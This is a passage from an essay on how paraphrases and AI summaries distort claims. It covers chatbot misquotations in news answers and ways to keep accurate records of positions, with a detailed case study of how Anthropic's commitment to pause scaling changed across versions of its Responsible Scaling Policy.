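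A chain of five paraphrases is more realistic. Belem and colleagues found that most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first paraphrase. Radiology sentences, however, kept getting worse. A small Claude model had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a claim and nothing reversed it, the figure after five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The actual increase was slower, but a later model that receives only the previous version has no information about which hedges are missing.

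### News answers and altered quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, is the largest test of chatbots' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 standard questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
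|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sources missing or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccuracy, including misquotation | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Inaccurate quotation, among the 1,053 answers with quotations | 12% |

The 45% counts answers with significant issues, which could include an accurate answer without a source, so it isn't a rate of false answers. Gemini raised the figure considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but they published many examples that readers can check.

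The misquotations resemble cases from alignment debates. A British union leader said workers couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted the leader as saying "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation". ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers. In another answer, it said a French politician lacked "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation".

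These rates are now out of date, and no one seems to have repeated the full study. The BBC's own answers had already improved between December 2024 and mid-2025, when the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, though the methods differed slightly. Even so, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gave the 45% figure in July as evidence for new rules. The problem persists, however. In August, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

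### Checking a summary against its source

Some researchers think models have largely solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) sets out their evidence before disputing it: people often prefer models' summaries to human ones, and some studies find that models' summaries contain fewer invented statements. Models can also read far more than people can. A model could search years of mailing-list posts for Yudkowsky's missing message about paperclips, and a person could then open the posts it finds.

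A model can also compare a summary with its source. Belem and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on part of this task. They showed it two versions of a sentence, without saying which was the original, and asked which expressed more certainty. They then repeated the question with the order reversed, in case the order affected its answer. For 240 pairs, they compared its answers with those of 129 people.

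The correlation used here is 1 when two sets of answers rank the pairs identically and 0 when they are unrelated. The model's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.47, while individual people's correlation with the rest of the group averaged 0.34. So the model was at least as good a judge as a typical person, but people agreed with one another only weakly. The percentages of distorted sentences given earlier all come from this model's judgements, and another reasonable judge could produce different ones.

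This test measures judgments of certainty, not the ability to find every error in a summary. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately models check an account of a named author's position against a long essay or a forum archive. Model judges can also have biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examines one that affects how they choose between human-written and machine-written summaries.

Breaking the evaluation of a summary into narrow questions may help. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a model judge a checklist that covers whether a summary omits words such as "may", turns a hypothesis into a fact, or presents a claim made by particular people as a broad consensus. The last item would be useful for checking the phrase "half of AI researchers".

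Checking quotations is simpler, because a text search can show whether the words appear in the source. It would catch Perplexity's version of the union leader's remark, but not a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong speaker. All five shortened versions of Good's sentence would also pass, because every word in them is his. The checklist includes a question about claims that are conditional in the source but definite in the summary, so a model that had Good's full paper might detect the missing "provided that".

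## How a field could keep accurate records of positions

A language model can compare a summary with its source only if someone has kept the source and knows which version the summary describes. Writers on alignment already have several ways to keep such records without new technology, but each takes some work and has gaps.

### Quotations, copies and edit notes

The simplest practice is to quote the exact words and give the date and place where they appeared, so that a paraphrase doesn't pass for the author's own wording. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures it would need before building or releasing more dangerous AI. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a blog post, attributes a promise to that policy in quotation marks, ending "we stop training". Anthropic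 (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". People expect a pause to end, and "and/or" means that the company could delay a release without pausing the scaling.

Quoting exactly takes little effort, but a writer can still cut the quoted sentence short, as the shortened versions of Good's sentence show. Readers therefore need to be able to find the whole text, which is harder when the text changes. Anthropic keeps the latest version of its policy at a single web address, so a link to that address leads to different words in different years. One online bibliography dates its entry for Anthropic (2023) to 19 September 2023, but the entry's abstract uses text that Anthropic first published in October 2024.

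A dated copy prevents this kind of mistake, but someone has to make it before the text changes. Anthropic's website has a separate file for every version, though a copy that somebody else keeps is better evidence because the author can't alter it.

Databases also need upkeep. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a record in a collection of AI laws and policies, lists 2023 as the date of proposal and 2024 as the date of enactment, although the first version took effect on 19 September 2023, the date on its cover. These date fields seem to suit laws better than company policies. In June 2026 the record still summarised the October 2024 version, although Anthropic had updated the policy in March 2025 and completely rewritten it in February 2026. The summary is usefully labelled as not yet checked by a second editor.

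Visible edit notes, such as the LessWrong wiki's revision history and Yudkowsky's dated 2024 preface, let readers tell old wording from new. A changelog lists the changes an author thinks worth mentioning, while a "redline" marks every altered word. In May 2026 Anthropic offered redlines for four smaller updates to its policy, but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed it most. Readers had to find those differences themselves, although a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

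### Letting authors check a summary

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo a draft newsletter summary of their debate and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them.

Yudkowsky asked people to stop describing things as his "main argument" unless he had called them that himself. He had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions, and other questions would have led him to emphasise other points. Shah had written that people should expect an existential catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out other kinds of solution, and suggested "by default" instead. Ngo rejected a line that said narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use them destructively.

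Shah had to check the corrections too. His draft said that Yudkowsky found Ngo's proposal to use narrow AI for alignment research plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". Shah then quoted Yudkowsky's description of it from the debate, "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get", and guessed Yudkowsky meant that it would still take a miracle.

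This is good evidence that an author can catch mistakes a careful summariser misses, but it is only one case, and everyone involved was willing to help. Checking takes time, and authors may not reply. Checking also lets them replace what they said with what they now wish they had said. The participants reduced that risk by publishing their correspondence, so readers can compare the draft with the objections. Shah later revised the summary and published it.

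### Passing as a believer

A critic can also test their understanding of a position without the author's help. Bryan Caplan, the economist who answered Yudkowsky's four statements in turn, proposed an "ideological Turing test" in 2011. The critic writes as if they held an opponent's view, and judges who do hold it try to tell the imitation from statements by other believers.

Suppose ten judges each compare one imitation with one real statement, and eight or more spot the imitation. Judges who guessed at random would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the writer has probably got something wrong. The test is a good defence against straw men. For example, anyone who wrote that intelligent machines will naturally want to dominate people would have trouble passing as Omohundro or Bostrom.

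The test needs a panel of willing believers, however, and their beliefs may have drifted from the source text. For example, the "misspecified goal argument" may have been more common among MIRI's followers than at MIRI itself, so a critic who repeated it might pass the test and still misdescribe MIRI. The test therefore works better for checking descriptions of what a group believes now than of what an author wrote years ago.

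### Forecasts with rules for scoring

A forecast is easier to check if its author records the date, the probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. This prevents disputes like the one over the dates in *AI 2027*, but good rules are hard to write. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, the company defined this as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers weren't sure whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

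The difference matters because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling the number of researchers, or how much each gets done, might achieve much less.

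Anthropic had to clarify the threshold again in July. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research while something else slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The company also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a better model. The page preserves the company's February 2026 goal of finding ways around Claude's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, described how it would judge success and expressed "moderate confidence". In October it reported meeting the goal early. Readers can see the original wording next to the outcome. But Anthropic graded its own work, and "moderate confidence" can't be scored for accuracy as a probability of 70% could.

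### Linking claims to their evidence

A more elaborate kind of record links each statement to its support. *Micropublications*, a paper on biomedical communication, describes a format for this, using claims, evidence and arguments. One of its diagrams redraws part of Greenberg's amyloid network to trace the claim that the protein builds up in muscle fibres before other damage appears. The papers at the start of the chain should contain the data, but they don't. Another article, in *The Lancet Neurology*, states the claim as fact without support.

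Such a network exposes a chain of citations that never reaches a source supporting the claim, but someone has to read every paper and decide which sentences make the same claim. The format lets one representative statement, called a "holotype", stand for others like it. If an editor grouped "may represent early changes" with a flat statement that the deposits come first, the network would hide the loss of qualification that Greenberg found.

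A record can also link to the right source but leave out its most important claim. The entry on Anthropic's 2023 policy in Claimer's *Public evidence library* mentions tests for dangerous capabilities and a system of safety levels, but not the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement for the British government, had called that commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

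### A full example: Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of the policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities whenever its "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering them could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous amount.

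If a test triggered before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
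| 1.0, September 2023 | "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety measures | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If a model in training needs stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" it | If a rival went ahead without equivalent measures, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
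| 3.0, February 2026 | In certain competitive situations | No general commitment to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | States that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures | If Anthropic is ahead, the commitment lasts only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |

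Anthropic didn't mention the pause in its two 2025 updates, but the changes could still affect when a pause would happen. In version 2.2, for example, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

The conditions in version 3.4 apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic has not committed to delaying, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

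A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains the exception for rivals. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act. The changelog for that version lists eleven notable changes but omits this one. A reader who relied on the changelog would think 2026 was the first time Anthropic made its safeguards depend on competitors.

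### The company's explanation and the headlines

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February rewrite: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. It said the new policy contained "more realistic unilateral commitments". The announcement discusses the old "if-then" commitments at length but never uses the word "pause", so readers could easily miss what had happened to the pause commitment, which Anthropic once considered the most notable part.

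Anthropic is more direct in the current policy. It describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and explains that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies setting the pace. But Anthropic overlooks the 2024 footnote in this description, unless it removed the footnote in 2025, and neither of that year's changelog entries mentions a removal.

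According to gu-log, *TIME*'s headline was "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". That fairly describes what happened to the general commitment to pause, but readers might think no commitment to delay remained. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", which is milder but doesn't identify the commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the *Journal*'s account was oversimplified but said it "doesn't seem wrong".

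The title of gu-log's post goes further, describing a pledge not to train if Anthropic couldn't "guarantee safety". The company had promised specific precautions, not a guarantee. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, more exactly describes the old safeguards as those required to keep risk at "an acceptable level".

A different pause made news on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, covered the same decision. Someone could easily shorten either headline to "Anthropic pauses AI", which would suggest that Anthropic had also stopped training models. The decision also doesn't show that any of the policy's conditions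 had been met, since Anthropic can pause even when none of them are.

### A model record

An entry for the original commitment might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic will pause or delay more capable AI if the required safety measures aren't ready |
| Holder | Anthropic as a company, not each of its employees |
| Date and place | 19 September 2023, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0, page 2 |
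| Wording | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| Conditions | Applies when scaling outstrips Anthropic's ability to follow the safety procedures for that level; allows an exception in an extreme emergency; the board can amend the policy |
| Status | No longer in force; Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 |
| Later changes | October 2024: exception for rivals. February 2026: narrower commitments that depend on competitors. April 2026: clarification that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
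| Last checked | 2 December 2026, when version 3.4 was current |

On that date, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest. The November release pause needs its own entry because it was an action rather than a promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) gives the next date to check for changes.

The version history shows that Anthropic did make an explicit commitment to pause in 2023, with an extreme emergency as the only stated exception. In the February announcement, Anthropic said it had always planned the policy as "a living document", and the first version did say that the framework "will evolve over time". But Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental", so readers had good reason to be surprised when it dropped the general commitment.

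The version history can't settle whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company had reserved the right to amend the policy, and says it did so before reaching the higher safety levels. Critics can reply that a commitment to pause means little if the company can remove it before it becomes inconvenient. The wording also can't show whether Anthropic would have paused, or how well it followed the rest of the policy. Comparing versions would not have revealed, for example, that Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests, which it disclosed in October 2024.

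### Weighing later testimony

When version 3.0 came out, an Anthropic employee who had helped develop the idea of such policies wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and wished the original hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. A critic replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, but accepted that this employee had always been clear and reasonable on the subject.

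Both accounts could be accurate, because people in the same company can understand its policy differently. The record therefore names the company as the holder of the policy, and individual employees' statements belong in separate entries. Claims about what "MIRI thinks" should be recorded the same way.

Authors usually know best what they meant, but they may misremember it or want to look consistent. Records should rely on dated texts for what authors said, and can use later testimony to help explain why. That testimony deserves more weight if it is specific, supported by a document from the time, or awkward for the speaker. Bensinger's admission that MIRI's terminology was confusing is more persuasive than a simple defence of MIRI would have been, because it was awkward to make.

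The Anthropic employee's testimony does well on some of these tests. The employee makes a concession by wishing the original had been clearer, and METR's 2023 introduction supports the claim about the general idea. In it, METR suggested that companies could write in some flexibility in case less cautious rivals rushed ahead. But Anthropic's first version had only the narrower exception for emergencies. The employee also began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, so their testimony is better evidence of the purpose of such policies than of what Anthropic's leaders intended in September 2023.

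The company's early statement to the British government is better evidence of that. In it, Anthropic described the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", and mentioned the commitment to pause in the next sentence. Adopting a policy unilaterally isn't quite the same as promising to keep it whatever competitors do, but the statement makes it hard to argue that readers imagined a unilateral commitment.

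### When records make people write less

A good archive also makes embarrassing sentences easier to find, and even an exact quotation can mislead readers unless the record includes the question the author was answering. During the argument over version 3.0, critics confronted another Anthropic employee with an old comment that the policy made clear when the company would pause. The employee replied that the comment had answered a complaint about vague wording and wasn't a promise that the policy would never change. The critics thought this missed their point, since clear conditions mean little if the company can change them.

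Fear of such quotations may stop people from writing at all. One writer on LessWrong complained that risk-averse people are increasingly "going dark", though this is only an impression. The embarrassment of breaking a public commitment gives companies a reason to keep it, but may also lead them to promise less. The employee who defended version 3.0 thought strict commitments had put pressure on staff to argue that models were below the thresholds, and now favoured making fewer such commitments.

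*Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues against writing in public mainly to influence future language models, and recommends privately recording conversations, keystrokes and screenshots for an AI to use. It is not about how summaries drift from their sources, although its title may suggest a solution to that problem. The writer describes recording an hour-long technical discussion and having an AI turn the transcript into a plan, which was faster and more accurate than typing it up. The risks considered are mainly hacking and legal trouble, not hostile quotation.

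Private recordings could still help people check their own memories. If Yudkowsky had kept a complete log since 2003, he might not have needed to offer $200 for his paperclip message. But outsiders couldn't check a private log, and its owner could release only the flattering parts. It would also contain the words of other people who may not have agreed to be recorded.

Authors can prove that they wrote something by a certain date without publishing it then. They run the text through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and post only the hash. If they later release the text, anyone can run it through the same program and compare the hashes. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, so a match shows that the text hasn't been edited. Authors could still release texts selectively, for example by posting hashes for ten contradictory forecasts and revealing only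 the one that came true.
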